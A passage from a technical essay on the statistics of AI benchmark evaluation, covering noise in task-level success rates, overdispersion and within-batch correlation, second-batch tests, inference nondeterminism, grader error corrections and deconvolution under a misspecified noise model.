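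A gap between two models on a single task therefore needs heavy shrinkage. If model A solves a task in all four attempts and model B solves it in one, the observed gap is 75 points. If the models have the same overall score, the best linear estimate of the true gap is 30% of the observed gap, or about 22 points.

Wang measured how common this situation is by computing the noise in the score difference on many benchmarks for every pair of models whose scores were not far apart. On most benchmarks, random variation in the answers contributed more to the uncertainty of the difference than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions, the standard error from the answers was typically more than twice that from the questions. At that ratio, true differences between two models account for at most a fifth of the variance of their question-level differences when each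 model answers each question once.

The share of variance that comes from true differences between tasks can be far smaller. Wang also reports figures for 150 models on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error of the difference between two models' scores was 1.9 percentage points, while true differences between tasks alone would produce a standard error of only 0.22 points, so their share of the variance was 1.3%. An evaluator who compared two such models task by task after a single run would see almost entirely noise, and would need about 70 attempts per task before true differences made up half of the variance. On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, the two standard errors were 1.5 and 0.25 points.

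Leaving out the correction for few attempts causes the largest errors here. The correction subtracts the sum of the two models' within-task variances, each divided by that model's number of attempts. Omitting it caused the 70% error in Wang's test on MATH500, which used five answers per question. The ratio of the two kinds of noise implies an error of about that size. If the standard error due to the answers is 1.9 times the other standard error, its variance is about 3.5 times as large, and averaging five answers reduces that to 0.7 times the other variance. In the example with four attempts and a raw correlation of 0.80, the error would be 233%.

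Large answer noise also has a benefit when comparing overall scores, since extra attempts can remove it. In Wang's example, a model solves half of a benchmark's 164 programming problems. Comparing two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions requires a gap of about 12 points for significance at the 5% level. Comparing them question by question or averaging many answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

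### When a difference in strengths is noise

Comparing a model with itself shows how large a difference noise alone can produce. Suppose the evaluator runs the model from the invented data set another four times on each task. The two sets of results should differ by one success on about 55 tasks, by two on 17 or 18, and by three on about 3. The fitted beta and the four-spike distribution give nearly the same numbers. A list of the 20 tasks with the largest gaps would look like a profile of strengths and weaknesses, even though every gap was due to chance. Only a gap of four successes would be surprising, since the expected number of such tasks is about 0.2 to 0.3.

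Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, used a similar baseline to study how irrelevant text affects a model's answers. They put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each question and compared 20 answers with this text to 20 without it. They estimated how large the changes would look from noise alone by repeatedly drawing both groups from the answers without the text, then subtracted this estimate from the observed changes. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but on the tenth of questions with the largest drops, its accuracy fell by 4 to 12 points more than noise would produce.

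As in the single-model case, resampling a question's own n answers understates the noise variance by a fraction 1/n. The shortfall is 5% with 20 answers and 25% with four, so an evaluator with few attempts should calculate the baseline from a fitted distribution instead. Zhang and colleagues describe their subtraction as a correction for the noise floor, not an unbiased estimate of the effect. Subtracting one average absolute change from another is only approximate, because the variances of noise and real changes add but their average absolute sizes do not.

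Using the same attempts to measure two quantities can create a correlation between them. Results seemed much more likely to change with the extra text on questions where the model was inconsistent without it. When inconsistency and change were measured on separate attempts, their correlation fell to 0.21. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. Correcting for noise can't turn a correlation of zero into a positive one, so there is no sign that the text makes the same questions harder for every model.

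To compare two models, an analyst can first estimate how much the true difference in their success rates varies across tasks, as a variance with an interval from resampling tasks. If the interval includes zero, the results give no good reason to claim that the models differ in more than their overall success rate. An interval above zero shows that the gap varies between tasks, but not that each model is better at some of them. For example, suppose models A and B both always fail one third of the tasks and both always solve another third, while on the rest A succeeds 50% of the time and B 90%. The gap then varies across tasks, although A does not outperform B on any of them.

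To show that A is better at particular tasks, the evaluator can pick the tasks with the largest gaps in A's favour, run both models on them again, and measure the gaps using only the new attempts. The selected gaps will shrink on average even if they are real. In the example with a raw correlation of 0.80, they should shrink to about 30% of their original size, and if they shrink to zero, the apparent strengths were noise.

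## Testing whether attempts behave like independent draws

Every estimate so far assumes that the attempts at a task succeed independently, each with the same probability p. But success also depends on conditions that can change, such as the wording of the prompt, the load on the server or the state of an agent's environment. Whether such a change violates the binomial model depends on which attempts share it.

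### Three ways to share a disturbance

Suppose an evaluator has two wordings of every task. The model succeeds 80% of the time with one and 20% of the time with the other. Each wording is equally likely under the test conditions, so every task has a true success rate of 50%. The evaluator can assign the wordings to four attempts in three ways.

An evaluation can pick a prompt wording at random for each attempt. If q is the success probability under the chosen wording, each attempt succeeds with probability E[q] = p, and the attempts are independent because the wordings are picked independently. The number of successes is therefore binomial with the averaged rate p. The same is true of a random seed, or of any server noise that changes from one request to the next.

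Another way is to pick one wording per task and use it for all n attempts. Given q, the count is binomial with mean nq and variance nq(1−q), so the law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[nq(1-q)] + \mathrm{Var}(nq) = np(1-p) + n(n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

The last term is extra variation that the binomial model doesn't allow, called *overdispersion*. A cached answer (a stored reply that the server reuses), a broken environment or one day's server state also causes it if it affects all attempts at a task. A *batch* is a group of attempts that the evaluator runs together. The *within-batch correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two attempts at the same task in the same batch, given the task's true rate. It equals Var(q)/(p(1−p)), which is 0.36 in this example. If the server always repeats a cached answer, q is 0 or 1 and ρ is 1.

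The evaluator can also use a fixed set of wordings, here each of the two wordings twice. Attempt j then succeeds with its own probability q_j, and these probabilities average p. The variances of independent attempts add up to

$$\sum_j q_j(1-q_j) = np(1-p) - \sum_j (q_j-p)^2,$$

so the counts vary less than binomial counts. In the extreme case, two wordings always work and two never do, and every task has exactly two successes.

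The expected numbers of tasks out of 200 are:

| Choice of wording | 0 of 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 of 4 | Standard deviation of observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pick for each attempt | 12.5 | 50.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| One pick per task | 41.1 | 43.5 | 30.7 | 43.5 | 41.1 | 0.36 |
| Each wording twice | 5.1 | 43.5 | 102.7 | 43.5 | 5.1 | 0.20 |

The stated test conditions determine what counts as a disturbance. If they specify the first wording, every task has a true success rate of 0.8, and the other wording would be a different test.

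### Why one batch cannot reveal a shared disturbance

An evaluator should also expect the middle row of the table from a benchmark with no disturbance in which half of the tasks have a true rate of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The same ambiguity arises with any disturbance that all attempts at a task share. Let H be the distribution across tasks of q, the success probability that applied during the batch. The counts depend on H exactly as they would depend on G without a disturbance. Deconvolving a single batch therefore estimates H, which mixes true variation between tasks with the effects of the disturbance. A goodness-of-fit test can't detect the disturbance, because it only checks whether some mixture of binomials could have produced the counts, and the mixture defined by H always could.

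De Finetti's theorem shows how general the problem is. If every ordering of the same successes and failures is equally probable, and the sequence of attempts could go on forever, then the attempts behave exactly as if someone had first drawn a success probability at random and then flipped a coin with that probability for each attempt. This holds even if the analyst doesn't know what the attempts share. Extra attempts in the same batch don't help, because they only let the analyst estimate H more precisely.

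The counts don't rule out the far-fetched possibility that all 200 tasks in the invented data set have a true rate of 0.525 and the server's state on the day determined which ones the model could solve. More plausibly, a cache or a faulty environment could have affected some of the tasks and made a moderately varied benchmark look more polarised than it is.

Counts that vary too little are easier to detect. No mixture of binomials gives two successes in four attempts a probability above 37.5%, but with each wording used twice the probability is 51%. But real differences between tasks can hide the effect. If the two wordings moved every task's rate up or down by 30 points, a standard deviation of more than about 17 points across tasks' true rates would make the variance estimate positive again. A good fit is therefore not evidence that attempts are independent.

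### Overdispersion relative to a Rasch model

Running several AI models on the same tasks provides more information, because researchers can predict one model's success rate on a task from the other models' results. The usual tool is the *Rasch model* from educational testing, which gives each AI model one ability and each task one difficulty, and sets the log odds of success equal to ability minus difficulty.

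Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted such a model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. The model fit both benchmarks much better with a beta-binomial distribution, whose parameter κ allows for overdispersion, than with a binomial one. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.995), but Buran and Čadek conclude that standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty.

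κ can be small just because AI models differ in which tasks they do well on, so it isn't a reliable measure of noise between runs. In the beta-binomial model, the success rate of one AI model on one task follows a beta distribution with parameters κp and κ(1−p), where p is now the Rasch prediction. The implied correlation between attempts is 1/(κ+1), so a smaller κ means more overdispersion. Suppose model A succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another, model B does the reverse, and all attempts are independent. The two models then have equal ability and the two tasks equal difficulty, so the Rasch model predicts 0.5 for every combination. The observed counts will mostly be close to zero or n, and matching their variance takes a κ of about 0.56, which implies a correlation of 0.64 even though the attempts are independent.

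The same question arises in a larger study. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, had ten small or inexpensive models search real software for 95 known security flaws. Each model made four passes with a preparatory security briefing and four without, for 7,600 passes in total. The researchers compared statistical models by how well they should predict left-out results, measured in log-likelihood units. The beta-binomial Rasch model beat the binomial one by 155 units, with a standard error of 21. Simecek and colleagues take this as confirmation that repeated passes are more correlated than binomial sampling allows. (They also write that a small κ means passes agree less than independent coin flips would, but it means they agree more.)

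Their other results suggest that at least part of the overdispersion comes from differences between models on particular flaws. The binomial model improved by 45 units when they let some flaws separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, so some of the apparent correlation between passes came from describing the success rates poorly. The models also miss different flaws. One pass from each of the four leading models finds 68 flaws on average, more than the 65 found by four passes of the strongest model. The Rasch model has no term for such differences, so κ absorbs them.

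If κ reflects noise shared within a batch, results will vary across reruns of the same benchmark by more than the binomial model predicts. If it reflects stable differences between models on particular tasks, results across reruns will vary no more than the binomial model predicts, and the extra uncertainty applies only to how the models would do on new tasks.

More attempts per task make a misfit easier to detect but don't reveal its cause. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) ran nine models 40 times on each of several hundred prompts, in categories such as refusing harmful requests and following detailed instructions. For each combination of model and prompt, they squared the difference between the observed and predicted number of successes and divided it by the binomial variance. This ratio should average 1 if both the Rasch prediction and the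 binomial model are right. If the prediction is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.8, the ratio averages about 15 with 40 attempts. With a single attempt and the same prediction, it is always 1, because success and failure are equally far from 0.5.

But the statistic would also average 15 if the prediction were right and the 40 attempts had a within-batch correlation of 0.36. Wang and colleagues found clear signs that the Rasch model didn't fit their data. When they left out one AI model and refitted the Rasch model, the prompts' estimated difficulties typically moved 2.5 to 3.6 times as far as in data simulated from the Rasch model with binomial noise. They write that this suggests departures from the Rasch model but doesn't identify the cause. Their reading of such evidence is sounder than the one in *HoF-Bench*.

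### A second batch on another day

To tell a shared disturbance from a stable property of the task, the evaluator has to run a second batch of attempts in which the disturbance can change but the task stays the same. Ideally, this batch runs on another day, with restarted environments and no cached answers.

The test compares how often attempts disagree. Two attempts at a task in the same batch share the same q, so one succeeds and the other fails with probability 2E[q(1−q)]. Two attempts from different batches have separately drawn values of q, so they disagree with probability 2E[p(1−p)]. The difference between the two is

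$$2E[p(1-p)] - 2E[q(1-q)] = 2E[\mathrm{Var}(q \mid p)],$$

which is zero if the batch has no effect, whatever G looks like. In the example with one wording per task, attempts in the same batch disagree 32% of the time, and attempts from batches with separately picked wordings disagree 50% of the time.

To test significance, the analyst can shuffle the batch labels among each task's attempts a few thousand times and count how often the gap is at least as large as in the real data. This works for any G because, under the binomial model, a task's outcomes don't depend on the batch.

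In the invented data set, 19.7% of pairs of attempts at the same task disagree. If the evaluator runs a second batch of four attempts on every task and the binomial model holds, pairs from different batches should disagree as often as pairs from the same batch. The gap between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A within-batch correlation of 0.1 would raise disagreement between batches to 21.9%, a gap of about three standard errors. A correlation of 0.05 would raise it only to 20.7%, which the evaluator could easily miss. Splitting the original four attempts into two batches of two would require no extra attempts, but the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The evaluator can also use the same comparison to correct the estimated true spread.

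Server state may change between runs, and this can cause small numerical differences that make runs diverge even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the word fragment with the highest score. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change the choice when the two highest scores are close.

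The effect on benchmark scores can be large. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 settings at temperature zero that differed in the type and number of processors and in how many requests they handled together. With the 16-bit number format BF16, a small reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across settings. With 32-bit numbers, it hardly varied. For comparison, the share of heads in 30 fair coin flips has a standard deviation of 9.1 points.

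An evaluator who repeated the test on one of these settings might get the same answers every time, find no within-task variance and conclude that the model always fails or always succeeds at each task. Running the second batch on different hardware would expose the mistake. The problem is probably smaller at higher temperatures, because random sampling in each attempt should outweigh the rounding.

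Service faults are another reason to spread attempts over time. Epoch AI's *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* names bugs and instabilities at the companies that serve the models as the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for newer models. A fault that lasts an hour can spoil every attempt at a task if the evaluator runs them all within that hour.

A second batch can only reveal effects that change between batches. If both batches use the same broken test file, its effect looks like a property of the task. The batches may also disagree because the provider updated the model between the two days. A shift in the average score is one sign of such an update, but an update can also help on some tasks and hurt on others, which may leave the average about the same. Running a third batch with the first set-up can help show whether the change was permanent.

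### Run order and duplicate outputs

Some checks use only records of when each attempt ran and what the model wrote, so they don't require a second batch. If a server slows down or an agent leaves files behind for the next attempt, success rates may drift with the order of the runs, or attempts close together in time may have the same result more often than attempts far apart.

Zhou and colleagues looked for both patterns in their study of LeetCode problems, with five numbered requests per problem. Average success rates differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between request numbers under the detailed prompt and 1.4 points under the minimal one. Cochran's Q, a test for such differences when the same problems appear under every number, gave p-values of 0.90 and 0.56 respectively. Among problems with mixed outcomes, pairs of requests with neighbouring numbers had the same outcome 49.7% of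 the time and other pairs 51.9%, so there was no sign that neighbours were more alike.

These checks are weaker than they look. Zhou and colleagues submitted all five requests together, and the provider may have processed them in any order, so the results are little help in detecting effects of time. The checks also can't detect an effect that touches all five requests equally. To test independence, the researchers recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately interleaving the requests.

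Interleaving also limits the damage from a temporary fault. If an evaluator attempts every task once before starting the second attempts, a short server failure will usually affect only one attempt per task, whereas it could ruin all four attempts at a task if they were made in a row. The fault then affects many tasks in the same run, but this is easier to notice because the overall score varies more between runs than it would if attempts were independent.

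If attempts are independent, the standard deviation of the overall score between runs is √(v/n), where v is the average within-task variance and n is the number of tasks. For the SWE-bench Verified data from Bjarnason and colleagues, which cover 500 tasks, this gives 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points for Devstral-2 at temperature 0.2 and 1.2 to 1.5 for DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0. The observed standard deviations at the recommended temperatures were 0.7 to 1.5 points. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is accurate only to within about 25%, but these figures show no sign of a large disturbance that moved whole runs up or down. A disturbance that helped some tasks and hurt others would not show up in the overall score.

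Duplicate outputs are the most direct sign of a cache. Long answers at a normal temperature should almost never match word for word. Even if each word had a 99% chance of matching, two 500-word answers would be identical less than 1% of the time. Short answers, such as a multiple-choice letter, often match by chance, so the evaluator should compare the model's full reasoning where it is available.

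Duplicate outputs are normal at temperature zero, so repeated attempts provide little new information. In a Thinking Machines experiment described in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced only 80 different outputs, all with the same first 102 tokens. Treating these as 1,000 independent attempts would greatly overstate the precision of the observed success rate.

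### Graders and prompts

The grader can also add variation, especially if it is another language model. To measure its random errors, the evaluator can save the model's answers and grade them again. If the grader's random errors are independent across answers, the counts stay binomial, and p becomes the probability that the model's answer passes this grader. The grader's contribution to the within-task variance is half the share of verdicts that change on regrading. In the invented data set, where the within-task variance is 0.098, a change in 4% of verdicts would mean the grader contributes 0.02, or about a fifth.

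Regrading doesn't reveal errors that the grader makes consistently. A grader that misreads a task's requirements and rejects every correct solution will reject them again on the second pass, and the task will look impossible. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore models a language model's repeated judgments of the same item as correlated, using a beta-binomial distribution. To find consistent errors, the evaluator needs a different grader or human labels.

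In the safety ratings that Messing analysed, differences between judges were the largest source of variance in the average rating. Noise between repeated runs and the overall effect of prompt wording each contributed less than 0.5%, but differences in how wording affected individual judges contributed 12.4%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, Messing found that average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. All effects of wording together made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. Wording could still matter for single tasks, because a wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others can leave the average almost unchanged while altering the success counts.

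An evaluator can test for an effect of wording in the same way as for an effect of the day. They give each task at least two wordings, make at least two attempts with each, and compare how often two attempts have different outcomes when they share a wording and when they don't. If outcomes differ more often between wordings, an evaluator who wants success rates averaged over wordings should pick a wording at random for each attempt, which keeps the counts binomial.

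## How errors in the noise model change the estimated spread

If an evaluator finds a within-batch correlation, or has run only one batch and can't test for one, how far the estimated spread can be trusted depends on what it is used for. In the invented data set, a within-batch correlation of 0.1 changes the estimated standard deviation of true success rates by only 4%. But the same correlation can account for all of the estimated variation in the gap between two similar models.

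### Correlated attempts inflate the spread

The usual estimate of the true spread, V̂, is the average covariance between two attempts at the same task. Write Y₁ and Y₂ for the outcomes of two attempts at a randomly picked task, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Under the binomial model they vary together only because they have the same p, so their covariance is the true spread V. If they also share a disturbance, the covariance has a second part:

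$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2)=\mathrm{Var}(p)+E[\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1,Y_2\mid p)]=V+\rho W.$$

Here W is the within-task variance and ρ is the within-batch correlation. If ρ differs between tasks, the formula needs its average weighted by p(1−p). The formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so adding attempts to the same batch makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce its bias. In the example where every task has p = 0.5 and a randomly picked wording moves its rate to 0.8 or 0.2, ρ is 0.36 and W is 0.25. With either 4 or 400 attempts per task, the estimated variance centres on 0.09, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, although the true spread is zero.

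Dividing the attempts among batches reduces the error, even if the analysis ignores the batches. With n attempts in batches of size b, only a fraction (b−1)/(n−1) of the pairs of attempts share a batch, so the error falls from ρW to ρW(b−1)/(n−1). With four attempts, two batches of two remove two thirds of the error, and four batches of one remove all of it.

Only disturbances that differ from task to task inflate the spread. A fault that lowers every task's success rate by five percentage points lowers the mean score but does not change the variance across tasks.

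To correct V̂ for an assumed ρ, the analyst also has to correct the estimated within-task variance Ŵ. Attempts that share a disturbance disagree less often, so Ŵ centres on (1−ρ)W. Substituting Ŵ/(1−ρ) for W gives

$$V=\hat V-\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\hat W.$$

The corrected intraclass correlation is (I−ρ)/(1−ρ), where I is the apparent one. For the invented data:

| Assumed ρ | Within-task variance | True spread (variance) | SD of true rates | Intraclass correlation |
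|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 | 0.151 | 0.389 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.382 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.140 | 0.374 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.356 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.109 | 0.330 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.053 | 0.230 | 0.21 |
| 0.61 | 0.249 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated spread falls to zero when ρ equals the apparent intraclass correlation. All 200 tasks would then have the same true rate, which is implausible.

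An evaluator with a single batch should report a table like this next to the estimate, because the counts can't rule out any of its rows and narrowing the range takes outside knowledge. Someone who is confident that ρ lies between 0 and 0.1 can also apply the correction to both ends of the sampling interval. The interval for the standard deviation is 0.36 to 0.41 at ρ = 0 and about 0.34 to 0.40 at ρ = 0.1, so 0.34 to 0.41 covers both sampling error and the uncertainty about ρ.

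The error is smallest on polarised benchmarks, because ρ multiplies the within-task variance and these benchmarks have little of it. A ρ of 0.1 would lower the standard deviation by 0.3% for Qwen-Turbo in the LeetCode study, where the apparent intraclass correlation is 0.95, and by about 6% for Kimi-K3 on GameLogicBench, where the correlation is 0.47.

Comparisons between models are much more sensitive to errors in the noise model. In the earlier example, two models' observed rates have a correlation of 0.80, and their true differences have an estimated variance of 0.021. If each model's attempts have a within-batch correlation of 0.1, and the two models' disturbances are unrelated, the estimated variance of each model's true rates falls from 0.151 to 0.140, while twice the covariance stays at 0.281. The variance of the true differences is then 0.140 + 0.140 − 0.281, or about zero. So a within-batch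 correlation too small to matter for either model's own spread could explain all of the apparent difference in their strengths.

### Grading errors

Random grading mistakes have the opposite effect. Suppose the grader passes a failed attempt with probability a and fails a successful one with probability b, independently each time. The probability that an attempt gets a pass is then

$$p' = p(1-b)+(1-p)a = a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

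Because the counts stay binomial, no test of the binomial model can detect the errors. The rates run only from a to 1−b, and their variance is (1−a−b)² times the variance of p. Dividing the estimated variance by (1−a−b)² corrects for this. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.10, the estimated variance rises from 0.151 to 0.151/0.774 = 0.195, the standard deviation from 0.389 to 0.442, and the mean from 0.525 to (0.525 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.574.

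The evaluator usually estimates a and b by having people check a random sample of graded attempts. The corrected variance is sensitive to these estimates. It is 0.175 if b is 0.05 rather than 0.10.

The counts limit how large these error rates can be. If b is 0.2, even a task the model always solves is no more likely to have four passes than three, since 0.8⁴ and 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 are equal. The invented data have 68 tasks with four passes and 28 with three, which is incompatible with an independent false-failure rate of 20%. At a rate of 10%, the expected share of these 96 tasks with four passes is at most 69%. The observed share is 71%, well within sampling error, and values of b up to about 13% remain plausible.

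All of this assumes that the grader's errors are random. A wrong answer key causes the same error on every attempt at a task, which looks like true variation between tasks. If a model has a 90% success rate on every task but 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the recorded rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, even though the true spread is zero.

The two kinds of error can therefore call for opposite corrections even when they affect the same number of results. Suppose the grader fails 10% of successful attempts and never passes a failed one. If the mistakes fall at random, correcting for them raises the estimated standard deviation for the invented data to 0.43. If they all come from tasks with broken answer keys, which are no harder or easier than the others, the correction lowers it to 0.37. In that case the recorded variance is (1−w)V + w(1−w)μ², where w is the share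 of tasks with broken keys, μ is the mean true rate and V is the true variance, and the estimate comes from solving for V. An analyst who knows only the error rate, and not how the errors cluster, can't tell which way to adjust.

### Replacing the noise model with a second batch

With two independent batches, the analyst can estimate the true spread without assuming binomial noise. Write r_i1 and r_i2 for the observed rates of task i in the two batches, and r̄₁ and r̄₂ for the batch averages. The estimator is the covariance across tasks:

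$$\hat C=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_{i1}-\bar r_1)(r_{i2}-\bar r_2).$$

Each observed rate is p plus an error that averages zero for that task. If the errors in one batch are unrelated to those in the other, the covariance between the two batches' rates equals Var(p). The errors can have any distribution, attempts within a batch can be correlated to any degree, and the batches can have different numbers of attempts. Computing the covariance subtracts each batch's average, which also removes any fault that shifted all tasks in that batch equally. With more than two batches, the analyst averages the covariance over all pairs.

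Comparing Ĉ with V̂ gives an estimate of ρ. Suppose that each of two batches of four attempts gives V̂ = 0.151, but the covariance between them is 0.130. The true standard deviation is then 0.36 rather than 0.39. The mean is still 0.525, so V + W is 0.249 and W is 0.249 − 0.130 = 0.119. Since V̂ exceeds V by ρW,

$$\rho=\frac{0.151-0.130}{0.119}\approx 0.18.$$

Of the pairs from different batches, 23.9% would disagree, compared with 19.7% of pairs from the same batch. That gap is about six times its standard error under the binomial model, so chance would be a poor explanation.

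The batches must not share anything that could disturb a task's result, such as a cache, a random seed, files left in an agent's environment, a period of server trouble, or a randomly picked wording. If one cache served both batches, the covariance would be 0.151 again and the analyst would wrongly conclude that ρ is zero.

The two batches must, however, share the model, the tasks and the stated test conditions. A drop from 0.151 to 0.130 would also occur without any within-batch correlation if the provider updated the model between batches and the old and new true rates had equal spreads and a correlation of 0.86. Running both batches within a few days, on a fixed model version, reduces this risk.

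If the grader makes independent random errors, the covariance still shrinks by (1−a−b)², so the analyst has to divide by that factor here too.

### Lord's compound binomial

The items on a test differ in difficulty, so an examinee has a different chance of answering each one correctly. Test theorists usually regard the binomial model as an oversimplification (Wilcox, 1978). For a fixed examinee, the number of right answers follows what they call a *compound binomial* distribution, the distribution of the number of successes in independent trials with unequal probabilities. This number varies less than a binomial count with the same mean, as do success counts when an evaluator uses each of a fixed set of wordings.

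Lord therefore combined the four-parameter beta curve for true scores with an approximation to the compound binomial. The approximation needs only one extra number, k, which measures how much the items differ. Hanson (1991), in *Method of Moments Estimates for the Four-Parameter Beta Compound Binomial Model*, sets out the resulting formulas. For a test of n items, the noise variance of the number of right answers is (n−2k)p(1−p) instead of np(1−p), and the variance of the true number-right scores is

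$$\frac{n^2\sigma_x^2-(n-2k)\,\mu_x(n-\mu_x)}{n(n-1)+2k},$$

where μ_x and σ_x² are the mean and variance of the observed scores. This is the correction for within-batch correlation with ρ = −2k/(n(n−1)). One formula covers both problems, with opposite signs. Ignoring a shared disturbance makes the spread look too large, while ignoring unequal items makes it look too small.

With unequal items, the estimated spread V̂ is too low by the variance of the item probabilities divided by n−1, so the error shrinks with more attempts. If the two wordings with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 are each used for two of four attempts, ρ is −0.12 and V̂ is too low by 0.03. With 20 attempts for each wording, V̂ is too low by only 0.002. A disturbance shared by a whole batch produces the same correlation however long the batch is, so adding attempts to the batch does not reduce the error.

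According to Hanson, Lord's method takes an estimate of the average error variance, or of the test's reliability, and chooses the k that reproduces it, rather than estimating k from the distribution of scores. An evaluator who uses a second batch to find ρ is doing much the same thing.

Unequal items can violate the binomial model, depending on how the tester assigns them. In *Binomial Test Models and Item Difficulty*, van der Linden considers examinees who either always or never answer a given item correctly. If the tester draws items at random for one of these examinees, the number of correct answers is exactly binomial, however much the items differ. But if all examinees get the same random set of items, their errors are correlated with one another, and the beta-binomial model for the whole group fails unless the items are practically identical. Drawing items separately for each examinee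 avoids this problem, as does drawing a new wording for each attempt on a benchmark.

The four-parameter beta has two additional parameters, the lowest and highest possible true scores. On a benchmark with random grading errors, recorded success rates lie between a and 1−b, so an analyst who knows the error rates can set the two limits to these values and fit the other two parameters as usual.

### What happens when the assumed noise is wrong

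Most of the theory on wrong noise models deals with additive noise, where each observation is a hidden value plus an independent error. Standard methods use the *characteristic function*, which breaks a distribution down into waves of different frequencies t. Low frequencies describe the distribution's broad outline, and high frequencies describe its fine detail. Noise damps the wave at frequency t by multiplying it by a factor ψ(t). Deconvolution divides by ψ(t) to restore the wave, so an analyst who assumes the wrong noise divides by the wrong factor.

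Meister (2004), in *On the effect of misspecifying the error density in a deconvolution problem*, works out what this costs when the sample grows without limit. The worst-case squared error approaches

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\,\sup_f\int\left|\frac{\psi_{\text{true}}(t)}{\psi_{\text{assumed}}(t)}-1\right|^2|\psi_f(t)|^2\,dt,$$

where f ranges over the distributions that the hidden values might have. Adjusting the amount of smoothing can't change this limit, unless the analyst gives up a method that would work with the right noise.

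The error can grow without limit as data are added. Suppose the noise is normal with variance 1, but the analyst assumes a variance of 1.1. The division then overstates the wave at frequency t by a factor of exp(0.05t²), which is 1.6 at t = 3 and 148 at t = 10. Any overstatement of the variance can make the error infinite, and more data make the estimate worse. Understating the variance leaves a finite error. The error can also be infinite if the analyst assumes normal noise when it really has a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, but it stays finite if the analyst assumes Laplace noise when it is really normal. Meister therefore advises choosing the variance too small rather than too large, and Laplace rather than normal noise, when in doubt.

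Assuming the wrong noise shape does less harm in simulations with realistic amounts of data. Comte, Rozenholc and Taupin (2018), in *Finite Sample Penalization in Adaptive Density Deconvolution*, generated data with Laplace noise and analysed them as if the noise were normal, and did the reverse, using the correct variance in both cases. The wrong assumption raised the estimation error only slightly across a wide range of hidden distributions. They consider their procedure robust "provided that the level of the noise is well calibrated". Contrary to Meister's advice, they suggest always assuming normal noise for samples of up to about 1,000.

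The two results are compatible because small samples let a method use only low frequencies, where normal and Laplace noise have nearly the same effect. For noise with variance 1, the damping factor at t = 0.5 is 0.88 for normal noise and 0.89 for Laplace noise. At t = 3 the factors are 0.01 and 0.18, but a method that chooses its smoothing sensibly won't use such high frequencies until it has far more data. In *Deconvolution with unknown error distribution*, Delaigle and Van Keilegom describe a theory in which the noise shrinks as the sample grows. It leads to the similar conclusion that the standard estimator is fairly robust if the analyst has a good estimate of the noise variance, though they still prefer Laplace noise as the default.

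The analyst often has to estimate the noise too. Johannes (2009), in *Deconvolution with Unknown Error Distribution*, points out that observations alone don't identify the hidden distribution if the noise is unknown, and assumes a second sample that consists purely of errors. Part of the estimate's total error would then exist even if the noise were known, and the rest depends only on the size of the second sample. No method can avoid this second part, but it becomes negligible if the second sample grows fast enough.

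### What carries over to success counts

Infinite errors don't carry over to task success rates. These rates lie between 0 and 1, and the success counts depend on only n moments of their distribution, so there are no arbitrarily high frequencies to amplify.

Meister's asymmetry also holds here, in a milder form. Assuming too much noise can produce a warning sign, such as a negative variance estimate. If attempts share a disturbance, the default binomial model assumes too little noise, an error that is numerically safer but harder to notice because it produces no such sign.

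The advice to get the noise variance right applies fully to counts. In additive problems this variance can be any positive number, but for counts it depends only on ρ once p and n are given, so ρ is the only quantity an evaluator has to calibrate.

The error here also has two parts, as in Johannes's analysis. Suppose an evaluator repeats a random 50 of the 200 invented tasks in a second batch of four attempts and uses them to estimate ρ. The estimate would have a standard error of roughly 0.065. If ρ is near 0.1, this contributes an error of about 0.008 to the estimated variance of true rates, compared with about 0.010 from the sampling of tasks. The combined error is 0.013, so dropping the assumption that ρ is zero increases the error only modestly. Adding tasks to the first batch alone would reduce only the 0.010 from task sampling. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from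 Semantic Observation Kernels*, accounts for both kinds of error in a single interval for a related problem, recovering a hidden probability distribution from a language model's outputs.

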